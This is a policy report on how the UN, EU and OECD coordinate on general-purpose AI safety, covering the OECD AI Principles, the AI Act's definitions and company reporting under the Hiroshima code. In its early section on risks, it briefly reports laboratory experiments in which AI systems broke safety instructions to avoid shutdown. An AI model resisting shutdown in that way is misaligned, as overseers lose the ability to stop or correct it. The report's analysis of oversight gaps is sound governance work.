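# How the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD coordinate on the safety of general-purpose AI

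## What the three bodies can and cannot do

The United Nations (UN), the European Union (EU) and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) all work on the safety of general-purpose AI, the technology behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. The OECD, a Paris-based organisation of 38 mostly wealthy democracies, writes definitions and principles and collects voluntary reports from companies. The EU has a law, the AI Act of 2024, with fines for companies that break it. The UN has a panel of scientists and a forum in which every member state can speak. These roles differ largely because the three bodies have different legal powers and member countries.

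### General-purpose AI and its risks

The EU AI Act (2024) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" and can be integrated into a variety of other systems. A large language model meets both conditions, since the same model can write a bank's software and answer a patient's questions, while a chess program meets neither.

The second edition of the International AI Safety Report (the Safety Report), a scientific assessment that grew out of a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, describes how developers train general-purpose AI models (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). They feed a model very large amounts of text, images or other data instead of writing out the rules it follows. When the model makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections inside it, known as weights. Further training then fits the model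 to particular uses. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, yet its developers still understand its inner workings poorly and learn what it can do mainly by testing it.

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks into misuse, malfunction and effects on society. Misuse, the simplest case, is when a person deliberately uses a model to do harm. Criminal groups and state-backed attackers already use general-purpose AI in cyberattacks. In one competition, an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with little supervision) found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software.

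In a malfunction, the system does something that neither its developer nor its user wanted. Malfunctions are often mundane, such as a chatbot inventing a fact about a medicine. The most extreme is loss of control, in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The Safety Report, whose evidence stops at December 2025, judged that the systems of that time lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (July 2026), however, cites laboratory experiments in which AI systems broke their safety instructions to avoid a shutdown, and it finds no reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems.

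AI can affect society even when every system works as its maker intended. Employment is the usual example, though the evidence so far conflicts. The United Nations report cites a relative fall of roughly 15% in the employment of American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, but also Danish data that show almost no effect. The Safety Report calls such effects on society "systemic risks". The AI Act uses the term differently, for risks that are specific to the most capable general-purpose AI models and could cause large-scale harm across the EU market or society, and legal duties depend on this definition.

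### Why states want to coordinate

A company in California can sell access to its model in Nairobi over the internet, and once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall them. The government of the country where harm occurs may have no authority over the company that built the model. For most governments this is the normal situation, because development is so concentrated. The United Nations report gives these figures for 2025:

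| | United States | China | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable AI models produced | 59 | 35 | 13 |
| Share of computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters | 75% | 15% | 10% |

Two countries account for nearly nine in ten notable models and 90% of the computing power. The second row leaves out clusters that their owners have kept secret. The first row probably understates the concentration at the top, since "notable" is a broad category and American and Chinese companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. Private firms produced 91% of the notable models, so companies make most decisions about safeguards and release dates. Several steps in the chip supply chain each have one firm with 80% or more of the world market. However, two of the firms that the report names are outside both countries: ASML in the Netherlands, which makes the machines that print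 the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan, which makes the chips.

Most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models, and government experts see mainly the test data that developers choose to share. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes the resulting choice for states other than the United States and China as one between proprietary American systems and Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The supplier of an American system can cut off access to it, while the supplier of a Chinese open-weight model can neither cut off access nor intervene when somebody removes the safeguards.

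Testing a frontier model is expensive, so it clearly makes sense to do it once and share the results. But not all states join international discussions for the sake of safety. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, report on the consultations before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which drew over 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help with skills, computing power and institutions) first, while most other groups put safety first. The wish to be included is also a motive. According to a UN count cited by the scientific panel, 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the major discussions of AI governance.

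### Legal powers and membership

All 193 UN member states sit in the General Assembly, with one vote each. The Assembly adopts most resolutions by consensus after informal negotiation. It makes recommendations to states, according to the United Nations' *Functions and powers of the General Assembly*, so a resolution on AI does not bind any government or company. *UN System, Explained* (2025), a guide from the Better World Campaign, an American group that supports the UN, says such resolutions have "political and moral clout" because every country has a vote and none has a veto. The Assembly has firmer powers over the UN itself, where it approves the budget and can create new bodies. In August 2025, according to CADE, a digital-policy project, it passed resolution 79/325, which set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel). The resolution also established the Global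 Dialogue.

The Security Council can bind states, because members of the United Nations agree under Article 25 of its Charter to accept and carry out the Council's decisions. The United Nations' *Voting System* sets out that a decision needs nine votes in favour from the Council's fifteen members and that, on anything other than procedure, any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it by voting against. An abstention does not block a decision. In practice, the Council could impose a rule on the leading AI developers only if the United States and China, which host them, both let it pass.

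Of the three bodies, only the EU has bound American and Chinese developers by law, although neither the United States nor China is a member. The AI Act is an EU regulation. *European Union regulations*, a summary on the EU's legal website EUR-Lex, explains that a regulation is binding in its entirety and applies in the member states without further national legislation. People can rely on it directly in national courts. The EU AI Act's *Article 2* extends the Act to every provider that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. (A provider is the company or person that develops a model, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name.) American and Chinese developers must therefore comply or stay out of the EU's very large market.

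That power works only where a company wants to sell. The Act does not cover research, testing or development before a model reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. It also exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. EU lawmakers can also change the rules, as they did in 2026 when they delayed by 16 months the Act's duties for "high-risk" AI systems, a separate category that includes AI in hiring and medical devices.

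The United States is a member of the OECD, and China is a "Key Partner", along with Brazil, India, Indonesia and South Africa. According to the OECD's *Members and partners*, Key Partners join policy discussions and regular surveys. The EU also takes part in the OECD's work. OECD governments could bind themselves through a Decision of the OECD Council, which is legally binding on every member that does not abstain. For AI they instead chose a political commitment, the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which contains the OECD's AI Principles. Governments that sign up to it, known as adherents, promise only their best efforts. Countries outside the OECD can also adhere.

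Instruments of this kind are soft law, meaning agreed rules that are not legally binding and work through reputation, peer review and imitation. An OECD committee of national officials reports to the Council on how governments are applying the Recommendation. Its 2024 report led to a revision of the text. The next report is due within five years of that revision, and later ones may come as much as ten years apart. That is slow compared with the pace of AI development. By one estimate in the UN Panel's report, the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. A member that ignores the Recommendation risks little more than embarrassment. Countries that want to join the OECD face a harder test, because its committees examine whether they are willing and able to apply OECD instruments.

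### Where the United States and China stand

The White House adviser Michael Kratsios told a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, "We totally reject global governance of AI," according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). The United States had already told the UN's 2025 session that efforts to control AI through global bodies were counterproductive. At a UN debate on AI governance, most countries asked for more cooperation and only the United States pushed back, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

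The United States has a more mixed record than the speeches suggest. It still adheres to the OECD Recommendation, and in July 2026 it sent a White House adviser to the Global Dialogue in Geneva, where she spoke about adoption and economic growth. It objects to binding rules at home as well. Tanner and colleagues describe an executive order of June 2026 under which developers may voluntarily give the federal government up to 30 days' access to certain models before release. The order expressly does not create a mandatory licence. Because the United States is unwilling to license its own developers, it is unlikely to let the Security Council do so.

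China presents itself as the champion of multilateral cooperation on AI and is building its own institution. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, with Shanghai as its likely seat, and 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it in July 2026. China has also accepted some of the OECD's work indirectly. In June 2019 the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies that includes China, welcomed AI principles drawn from the OECD text. China was not among the 44 members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence when that body merged its work with the OECD's in July 2024, though Brazil, India and Singapore were.

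### Four meanings of coordination

Diplomats use the word "coordination" for at least four different activities, and a country can take part in one while refusing another.

Sharing evidence requires the least commitment from governments. They agree to work from a common account of what AI systems can do and what harm they cause, but each remains free to draw its own conclusions. The UN Panel and the Safety Report both provide such an account, and the OECD supplied the Safety Report with scenarios of AI progress up to 2030. Both address the evidence dilemma, in which policymakers need evidence before they act but may get it only when it is too late. The UN Panel's mandate does not allow it to prescribe policy, and its co-chairs declined to make recommendations because they said this would politicise the evidence.

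The OECD specialises in shared definitions, which matter to companies that sell in many countries and to statisticians who compare countries. The AI Act repeats much of the OECD's definition of an AI system word for word, and the UN Panel's report describes AI in similar terms. The United States has also agreed to the OECD definition, despite its objections to global governance.

The three bodies differ most on shared rules. The EU's rules are legally binding, but only for its own market. The OECD promotes its Principles and tracks how companies apply the Hiroshima code of conduct, a voluntary code for developers of advanced AI that the G7 group of rich democracies issued in 2023. The UN adopts resolutions and provides a forum for discussion. Elsewhere, countries have set their own rules, and the UN report criticizes national AI laws that contradict one another.

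Shared warnings are more urgent. One government or company tells the others about an incident or a newly discovered danger in time for them to act. The EU relies on legal duties to report serious incidents. The OECD maintains a database of such incidents, which helps researchers find patterns but works mostly after the fact. G7 leaders discussed sharing incident reports at their June 2026 summit in Évian. The UN's closest equivalent is a series of thematic briefs that the UN Panel plans to issue between its annual reports, but briefs take much longer to issue than alerts.

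### Main steps, 2019 to 2026

- **May 2019:** The OECD adopts its Recommendation on AI. G20 leaders welcome principles drawn from it in June.
- **October 2023:** The G7 issues the Hiroshima code of conduct.
- **November 2023:** Governments at the Bletchley summit call for the scientific assessment that becomes the Safety Report. The OECD updates its definition of an AI system.
- **May 2024:** The OECD revises its Recommendation to take account of generative AI. A second AI summit meets in Seoul.
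- **July 2024:** The EU publishes the AI Act in its Official Journal.
- **September 2024:** UN member states adopt the Global Digital Compact, in which they commit to a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI.
- **January 2025:** The first Safety Report appears, shortly before the Paris summit in February.
- **July 2025:** The EU code of practice appears, a voluntary code through which providers can show that they meet the Act's duties for general-purpose AI models.
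- **August 2025:** The UN General Assembly establishes the UN Panel and the Global Dialogue.
- **February 2026:** The second Safety Report appears. The General Assembly appoints the UN Panel's 40 members.
- **July 2026:** The UN Panel releases its preliminary report on 1 July, and the Global Dialogue meets for the first time on 6 and 7 July.
- **August 2026:** The AI Act's transparency rules take effect on 2 August, after the EU has deferred the duties for high-risk systems.

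## The OECD's definition of AI and its AI Principles

In May 2019, OECD ministers adopted the Recommendation on AI, the first intergovernmental standard on the subject. This was more than three years before ChatGPT came out, and the OECD has since revised the Recommendation twice to keep up with the technology.

### Origins

The OECD began holding meetings on AI policy in 2016. In May 2018 its digital policy committee decided to form an expert group, and more than 50 people from governments, companies, trade unions, universities and civil society joined. The group met four times between September 2018 and February 2019, according to the OECD. The committee approved a draft of the principles in March, and ministers adopted them on 22 May as a non-binding recommendation.

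Forty-two countries signed the OECD AI Principles at the start: the OECD's 36 members at the time plus Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania, as AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reported. The G20 adopted its version on 9 June, according to OECD Observer's *What are the OECD Principles on AI?*. This extended the principles to China, India and Russia, which had not signed the OECD text.

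### Five principles and five recommendations

The five principles are mainly for "AI actors", the OECD's term for anyone who plays an active part in a system's life, from design to retirement. In their current form they come to this:

1. AI should benefit people and the planet, for example by reducing inequality and protecting the environment.
2. AI actors should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy.
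3. They should be open about their systems, so that people know when they are dealing with AI and can challenge an output that harms them.
4. AI systems should be robust, secure and safe throughout their lives.
5. AI actors should answer for how their systems work, keep records that make decisions traceable, and manage risks at every stage.

The five recommendations are for governments, which should:

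1. invest in AI research and development and encourage private investment;
2. foster the data, computing power and networks that AI needs, and wide access to them;
3. help trustworthy AI move from research into use, for example through controlled trials, and make their rules work with those of other countries;
4. teach people to use AI and support workers whose jobs it displaces;
5. co-operate internationally, including on technical standards and comparable statistics.

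Most of the recommendations are about developing AI and helping societies adapt to it. Safety comes in mainly through the fourth principle.

### The safety principle and the 2024 revision

Under the opening clause of the fourth principle, AI systems should function appropriately and pose no "unreasonable safety and/or security risks" in normal use, foreseeable use or misuse, or other adverse conditions. The 2019 version mentioned only safety risks, and the OECD added security in May 2024.

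The more important addition of 2024 is a clause on stopping AI systems that "risk causing undue harm or exhibit undesired behaviour". Under this clause, mechanisms should be in place, "as appropriate", so that such systems can be "overridden, repaired, and/or decommissioned safely as needed". The 2019 text had no such clause, although its second principle listed a "capacity for human determination" among the safeguards that AI actors should provide.

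The OECD (2024) proposed the clause in its review of the Recommendation, in light of discussions at the Bletchley summit about the risk of losing control of AI. The final text adds "safely" and "as appropriate" to the review's suggested wording. "Safely" improves the clause, because abruptly switching off a system that helps to run a hospital or a power grid could itself do harm. "As appropriate" weakens it, since it leaves AI actors to judge when they need an override. The clause also contains no test of whether an override works. This is a serious gap for highly autonomous systems, given the UN Panel's finding that no reliable methods exist for keeping control of them.

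Under a third clause, also new in 2024, mechanisms should strengthen information integrity where technically feasible, while respecting freedom of expression. The OECD added it in response to the spread of convincing AI-generated text, images and video.

In 2024, the OECD also moved the clauses on traceability and systematic risk management from the safety principle to the accountability principle, because they apply to all the principles. It widened the list of risks to include violations of labour and intellectual property rights.

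The OECD (2024) announced the revision as a response to "general-purpose and generative AI", but neither term appears in the principles. The most relevant change for general-purpose AI is to the second principle, whose safeguards now cover deliberate misuse, accidental misuse and uses outside a system's intended purpose. A model that can do a wide range of tasks has no single intended purpose, so a safeguard designed for one purpose would miss many of its uses. The third principle now also covers information about a system's capabilities and limitations. The principles that China and the rest of the G20 welcomed in 2019 include none of these changes.

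### The definition of an AI system

In the 2019 text, an AI system was a machine-based system that could make predictions, recommendations or decisions for a given set of human-defined objectives, and so influence real or virtual environments. The OECD changed this in November 2023, before it had finished the wider review. In a note on the new wording, the OECD gave a reason for each edit:

- Objectives no longer have to be "human-defined" and may be "explicit or implicit". A programmer can write an objective into a system directly, but ChatGPT acquired its objectives partly by imitating human text and partly from human feedback.
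- A system now "infers, from the input it receives", how to generate its outputs. An image classifier, for instance, passes the pixels of a picture through a neural network to arrive at a label. People or other machines may supply the input.
- "Content" joins the list of outputs, to make clear that the Recommendation covers generative AI.
- "Physical" replaces "real", because virtual environments are real too.
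- "Adaptiveness after deployment" covers systems that go on changing in use, such as voice recognition that adjusts to its user.

The change to how the definition describes objectives matters most for safety, because under the old wording a developer could have argued that the definition didn't cover a system pursuing a goal nobody had given it.

The OECD hurried because others were about to write definitions of their own. It wanted its wording to match the rules then in preparation in the EU and Japan, and Digital Watch's *OECD's updated AI definition paves the way for EU's comprehensive AI regulation* reported that the OECD expected the AI Act to incorporate the new text. The Act's definition, in its Article 3, is indeed very close:

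| Element | OECD, 2023 | AI Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of thing | "a machine-based system" | the same |
| Autonomy | systems "vary in their levels of autonomy" | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" |
| Adaptiveness | systems also vary in "adaptiveness after deployment" | "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" |
| Objectives | "for explicit or implicit objectives" | the same |
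| Inference | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | the same |
| Outputs | "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" | the same |
| Effect | "can influence physical or virtual environments" | the same |

The only substantive difference between the OECD's definition and the EU AI Act's is how they treat autonomy and adaptiveness. The OECD mentions them in a separate sentence about how AI systems differ from one another. The Act includes them in the definition itself, so a system needs some autonomy to count as AI, but the word "may" makes adaptiveness optional. The Act's phrase "varying levels" comes from the OECD's 2019 text, although the OECD had already dropped it because readers might think that a single system's autonomy rose and fell over time. The difference hardly matters for general-purpose AI, since chatbots and agents easily meet both definitions.

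The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, used the updated definition in its convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. According to the OECD, the United States and the United Nations also use its definition and its account of an AI system's lifecycle in their rules or guidance. This claim is loose because it includes guidance, which is not binding. The American example in the OECD's 2024 review is the National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk management framework, which borrows the OECD's scheme for classifying AI systems.

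### Why a shared definition matters

A common definition of AI lets a company that sells software in several countries decide once which of its products are AI, and lets regulators in those countries compare their findings about the same product. If one country's law covered only recruitment software that learns from data, while another's also covered software that follows rules written by experts, a company selling in both would have to sort its products twice. It might also redesign a product to escape one of the laws. The OECD's definition is broad enough to cover both kinds of software, since it typically includes both machine learning and "knowledge-based approaches".

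A shared definition saves companies some work in determining which products a law covers, but their duties may still differ completely from one country to the next. It helps the developers of the largest models less, because the OECD Recommendation defines an AI system but not a general-purpose AI model. The EU AI Act's rules for such models depend on a separate definition with no OECD counterpart.

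### How the OECD encourages governments to comply

The Recommendation is not legally binding, so the OECD relies on regular reporting and comparison between countries to hold governments to it. By May 2024 it had 47 adherents: the 38 OECD members, the EU and eight other countries, including Brazil, Egypt, Singapore and Ukraine.

Countries report their AI policies through the OECD.AI Policy Observatory, a website the OECD launched in February 2020. Twice a year the OECD invites an official in each participating country to report new policies in a standard format, and anyone can search the results. In January 2024 the database held 1,020 initiatives from 70 jurisdictions. According to the OECD (2026), it now covers more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations. The observatory's greatest practical value is probably that a civil servant drafting an AI strategy can look up what others have tried.

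The database is a weak measure of compliance because governments choose what to submit. Saudi Arabia has submitted more than 60 policies and ranks third in the world for contributions, according to Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia becomes first Arab nation to join Global AI Partnership* (2026). That is evidence of diligent reporting, but little evidence of how safely anyone there builds or uses AI.

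The Global Partnership on AI gives countries a stronger reason to sign the OECD's AI Principles. Fourteen countries and the EU founded it in June 2020 to connect AI research with policy. It merged with the OECD's AI work in July 2024 to cut costs and duplication and to put OECD members and non-members "on an equal footing", as the OECD (2024) proposal put it. Ministers set its direction, and a plenary that meets twice a year approves its work programme. More than 500 experts advise it.

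A country that wants to join must adhere to the Recommendation, show that it actively promotes responsible AI, be able to nominate qualified experts and pay €20,000 a year, according to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*. Existing members decide by consensus whether to admit it. Malta and Saudi Arabia joined in February 2026, bringing the total to 46.

Croatia is an example of this pressure. Its government approved a letter of intent to join the Global Partnership, and tportal's *Hrvatska ulazi u Globalno partnerstvo za AI* reported that joining is one of the conditions for Croatia's entry into the OECD. This pressure does not apply to the United States, which is already a member, or to China, which has not applied for membership.

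The partnership mostly provides analysis and practical help. At their February 2026 meeting in New Delhi, ministers asked for better policy tracking, live data on computing capacity and more study of AI agents, according to the Global Partnership on AI (2026). They also wanted more companies to report voluntarily under the Hiroshima code of conduct.

### Measuring governments and AI systems

In February 2026 the OECD (2026) published an index of how far countries have put the Recommendation into practice. So far it covers only OECD members, and the OECD warns readers to treat year-to-year changes with care because the underlying data may change. The OECD explains that the index concentrates on the five recommendations to governments. This is a more important limit, because a country could score well through research spending and computing power while its companies neglected the safety principle.

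The OECD has also tried to measure what AI systems can do. Its capability indicators rate AI on nine human abilities, including language, problem solving, creativity and handling objects. Each has a scale from level 1, for tasks AI has largely solved, to level 5, for performance equal to a human's in real conditions. According to CADE's *OECD releases framework to evaluate AI capabilities against human skills*, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, reached level 3 for language.

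A scale of this kind could help officials who cannot interpret technical benchmarks, but it is hard to keep up to date. The OECD's *From PISA to AI* acknowledged that the ratings already needed updating for the systems of 2025, and described plans for new scales in early 2026. Models have improved greatly since GPT-4o, so a minister who relied on its rating today would badly underestimate current models.

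### Whether adherents changed their policies

Governments have produced many AI policies since 2019. The OECD's 2024 review found that 41 adherents had a national AI strategy and three more were writing one, whereas only a few countries had one in 2017. Italy, Korea, Lithuania and Türkiye drew on the Principles for their national strategies, Denmark and Ireland included them in guidelines for public bodies, and Japan used them in drafting guidelines for business.

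The evidence on safety is weaker. The review's examples of the safety principle in practice include Canada's rule that federal bodies must publish an impact assessment before they automate administrative decisions, and laws on self-driving cars in six countries. Countries would have needed laws on self-driving cars even without the Principles. None of the safety examples concerns general-purpose AI.

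The OECD was also assessing its own Principles, largely from what governments told it, and it did not compare countries that had adopted them with similar countries that had not. The review is good evidence that officials use the Principles, but much weaker evidence that the Principles changed what officials did.

The Global Center on AI Governance, a research group, compared AI policy in 135 countries using data from November 2023 to September 2025. It found evidence that countries were putting their active frameworks for responsible AI into practice in only 55% of cases, and in 45% in the global South, according to Zawya's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*. The study did not separate out countries that adhere to the OECD's principles, so its results don't show whether adhering to them helps. They suggest that a count of published strategies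 overstates what governments have done.

### Are the Principles too general?

Some governments that had signed the Principles also found them too vague. In their answers to the OECD's 2023 questionnaire, they said their main difficulty was turning broad values into practical measures. Several thought regulation was also needed. One asked for better testing methods and standards, and for more work on whether the Principles are effective against the risks of frontier AI (the most capable models).

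The OECD AI Principles let a frontier developer decide for itself which risks are "unreasonable", which harm is "undue" and when an override is "appropriate". They set no threshold of computing power or capability above which a developer must do more, and they do not give any authority the right to inspect a model. Two companies could both claim to follow the Principles even if only one could reliably shut down its agents.

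Defenders of the Principles reply that the generality is deliberate. The OECD wanted a text flexible enough to last in a fast-moving field, and detailed rules written in 2019 would have missed chatbots. Broad wording also let governments with very different views on regulation sign. Other instruments can supply the detail. In February 2026 the OECD issued guidance for multinational companies, including those that develop models, on how to identify and deal with the risks of AI. Every OECD member, 17 other governments and the EU backed it, according to AlgeriaTech's *What the OECD published and why now*.

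This is a good defence of the definition, which legislators have copied into binding law almost unchanged. It is a weaker defence of the safety principle, because the new guidance is also voluntary. A frontier developer that doesn't build an override breaks no enforceable OECD rule, and will have to build one only where legislation requires it.

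## Company reports to the OECD under the Hiroshima code of conduct

Since February 2025 the OECD has published reports in which companies describe how they manage the risks of their AI systems. The companies report against the Hiroshima code of conduct, which the G7 wrote. Reporting is voluntary, and the OECD does not check what the companies say.

### From the G7 code to the OECD's questions

G7 leaders launched the Hiroshima process at their summit in Japan in May 2023, in response to the rapid spread of generative AI. On 30 October they issued the code, formally the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*, a guide from an advocacy group called the Center for AI and Digital Policy, summarises its 11 actions. Developers should:

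1. identify and reduce risks throughout a system's life;
2. watch for vulnerabilities and misuse after release;
3. report publicly on what their systems can and cannot do;
4. share information with others, including about incidents;
5. adopt policies for governance and risk management;
6. invest in security;
7. help users to recognise AI-generated content;
8. fund safety research;
9. apply AI to global problems such as disease and climate change;
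10. support international technical standards;
11. put safeguards on the data they feed into their systems.

In March 2024 G7 ministers, meeting in Trento, Italy, called for tools to monitor how organisations that committed to the code were applying it. They gave the job to the OECD. Twenty organisations from 10 countries tested a draft questionnaire between 9 July and 6 September, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The participants included AI developers, start-ups, universities and firms that audit AI. The OECD opened the finished reporting framework on 7 February 2025.

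### How a company reports

The main outside assessment of the framework is *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), from two American research groups, the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology. HAIP stands for Hiroshima AI Process. According to their assessment, an organisation can take part only if it develops or deploys advanced AI and is based in an OECD country, a member country of the Global Partnership on AI or a country that adheres to the OECD Recommendation. The location rule excluded organisations in 13 countries whose governments support the Hiroshima process, including Indonesia, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates. It also excludes Chinese developers, since China belongs to none of the three groups.

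The first version of the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* had 39 questions for companies to answer, in seven sections. On risk assessment, the OECD asked how the company defines "unreasonable risks", how it tests whether a model is ready to leave development, and whether independent experts take part. On incidents, it asked whether outsiders can report a problem to the company and whether the company records how it responded. On information sharing, it asked how the company tells others about vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse, and whether it reports incidents publicly.

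A company reporting under the code ticks a box to confirm that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge. The OECD publishes each report in full under the company's name, and the company must leave out anything confidential. The OECD warns readers that it does not "review, screen, verify, or redact" what companies submit. It lists participating companies under a Hiroshima brand, but this does not mean that it endorses them or certifies that they comply with the code.

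### What Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic, which develops Claude, submitted its first report on 15 April 2025. It was 10 pages long, compared with 30 for OpenAI's and 60 for Microsoft's. In 33 of the 39 answers in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), Anthropic did little more than direct the reader to other pages on its website, usually its Transparency Hub. One five-part question covered how the company protects its model weights, how often it reviews its security and whether it has a programme to detect insider threats. Anthropic answered all five parts with one sentence that named two sections of the hub.

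A few answers are more informative. Anthropic has signed an agreement with other members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and advances in capability. With each release, it publishes a system card that describes the model's tests and limitations. It teaches all new staff about its Responsible Scaling Policy, under which it adds safeguards when a model reaches certain capability thresholds.

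The report doesn't disclose how many incidents Anthropic had dealt with, what it had told other developers under the agreement, or whether a test had ever delayed a release. Some details may be on the linked pages, but Anthropic updates its hub with new releases, so the links may no longer lead to what was there in April 2025.

OpenAI wrote out many more of its answers. Its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) states that a model with a "High" capability score needs safeguards before release, and one with a "Critical" score needs them before further development. The report adds that more than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, tried to make GPT-4o misbehave before its launch. These details are useful, but OpenAI itself decides whether its safeguards are sufficient.

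Both companies also answered "yes" when the OECD asked whether they use incident reports, including those from other organisations, to identify risks. The form offered only "yes" or "no", so a reader can't tell whether either company had ever changed anything because of such a report.

### The first round

The OECD published the first 19 reports in spring 2025, and a twentieth organisation reported in May. The OECD analysed these 20 reports in *How are AI developers managing risks?*, published that September. Five more reports, including one from Amazon, brought the total to 25 by the end of the year.

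Twenty-four organisations had reported by late November 2025, including a preparatory school in South Korea. Bogen and colleagues counted nine Japanese and seven American organisations among them. Eighteen of the 24 had at least 250 employees and three had fewer than ten.

The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* summarises its findings. Developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards, as Anthropic and OpenAI describe. Many organisations used adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system fail, and some used AI tools to test other AI systems. Larger technology firms focused on risks to society as a whole and had more advanced evaluation methods. Companies that sell to consumers tended to publish documents about their models, while those that sell to businesses mostly disclosed information through contracts. Most organisations told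 users when AI was involved, but few apart from some large firms used technical tools such as watermarks.

Meta, xAI and the French company Mistral, all large developers, had no report on the OECD's website by the end of November 2026. Because reporting is voluntary, their absence could mean that their safety practices are weak or simply that they saw no benefit in taking part. The OECD's findings therefore cover only companies that chose to report, and probably make the industry as a whole look better than it is.

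### Version 2.0

Companies that took part in the first round asked the OECD for clearer guidance, more structured answers and separate questions for different kinds of organisation. They also asked it to update the questions regularly as new risks emerged. The OECD tested a new version with organisations from seven countries and launched it in Paris on 28 May 2026. Microsoft, one of the reporting companies, said it contributed to the task force that developed the new version, according to IT Brief Australia.

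A company now states whether it develops models, builds applications on them or puts AI systems to use, and the form shows which questions are meant for each role. Tick-boxes replace many of the open questions. According to the OECD (2026), this should make reporting easier for small and medium-sized businesses in particular. The questions about safety have also become more specific, as the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* shows:

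| Subject | First version (2025) | Version 2.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Unreasonable risk | How the company defines and classifies it | Also, the threshold at which a severe risk becomes "unreasonable" |
| Outside testing | Whether independent experts help, and how | Also, whether national AI safety institutes take part |
| Release | How the company tests whether a model is ready | Also, who decides, on what evidence and with what safeguards |
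| Incident reports | Whether the company uses them, yes or no | How they lead it to reassess risks and take corrective action |
| Reporting channels | Whether outsiders can report problems | Which of 12 groups can use the channels, and whether always or only when relevant |
| AI agents | No specific question | Whether the company develops or deploys them, and how it controls them |

The OECD now asks developers to explain how they judge which risks are unreasonable, which improves on the OECD Principles. The question on AI agents is also an improvement, because a company can tick "Not currently implemented" under controls. That answer would be awkward for the company, and readers would notice it much more easily than a vague paragraph.

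However, the tick-boxes don't show how much testing a company does. It can tick "internal red teaming" whether it tests a model for an afternoon or for six months. The questions on incidents don't cover how many a company has had.

### The 2026 round

The OECD asked companies to report by 1 September 2026 if they wanted to be included in its next analysis. It published 31 reports on 2 October and four more in November, so this round is already larger than the first. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft reported again, and Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models, reported for the first time. The OECD does not appear to have published its analysis of the round by the end of November.

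Ten of the 35 reports came from French organisations, including RATP, which runs public transport in Paris. No French organisation had reported in the first round. Political encouragement probably contributed to the increase, since France held the G7 presidency in 2026 and the OECD launched the new version at an event alongside a G7 ministers' meeting in Paris.

At the launch, the OECD named 55 organisations that had promised to use version 2.0, but only 20 of them had a 2026 report online by the end of November. Mistral and Amazon were among those that did not. The OECD accepts reports at any time, so both could still submit one. At least nine of the first 25 organisations to report had not done so again, although the OECD invites them to update their reports every year.

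### Does voluntary reporting build common practice?

The OECD (2025) argues that voluntary reports give companies "common reference points" and so help good practices spread. Companies can see how their competitors handle the same problem, and business customers can use the reports to choose a supplier.

The evidence is strongest for effects inside companies. Several participants told the OECD that writing a report had clarified who was responsible for what and had improved communication between their technical, legal and executive teams. Bogen and colleagues also found internal benefits. It is less clear whether reporting changed how companies build or release AI. Bogen and colleagues surveyed companies on whether reporting had encouraged them to change their policies, but did not publish a count of the answers.

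Even where companies have similar practices, the Hiroshima code may not be the reason. Anthropic lists its Responsible Scaling Policy under both the code and two sets of commitments from the 2024 Seoul summit. In *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, Hersey (2025) observed that companies in the first round of reports emphasised the influence of EU legislation on how they govern AI. Capability thresholds could have spread just as widely without reports to the OECD.

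The reports are also hard to compare. Bogen and colleagues read the 24 reports then available and found that they ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described practices across the whole company, ten combined these with details of particular models, and one focused on its models. About a third used links extensively. Companies under intense public scrutiny sometimes gave less detail than others, even though they had the staff to give more.

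A more serious problem is that the reports' claims are hard to verify. Most organisations did not clearly separate what they already did from what they were planning or trying out. They described their safety tests but rarely gave figures, such as error rates, that would show whether the tests worked. Readers can therefore learn that a company has a process for stopping a dangerous release, but not whether it would work.

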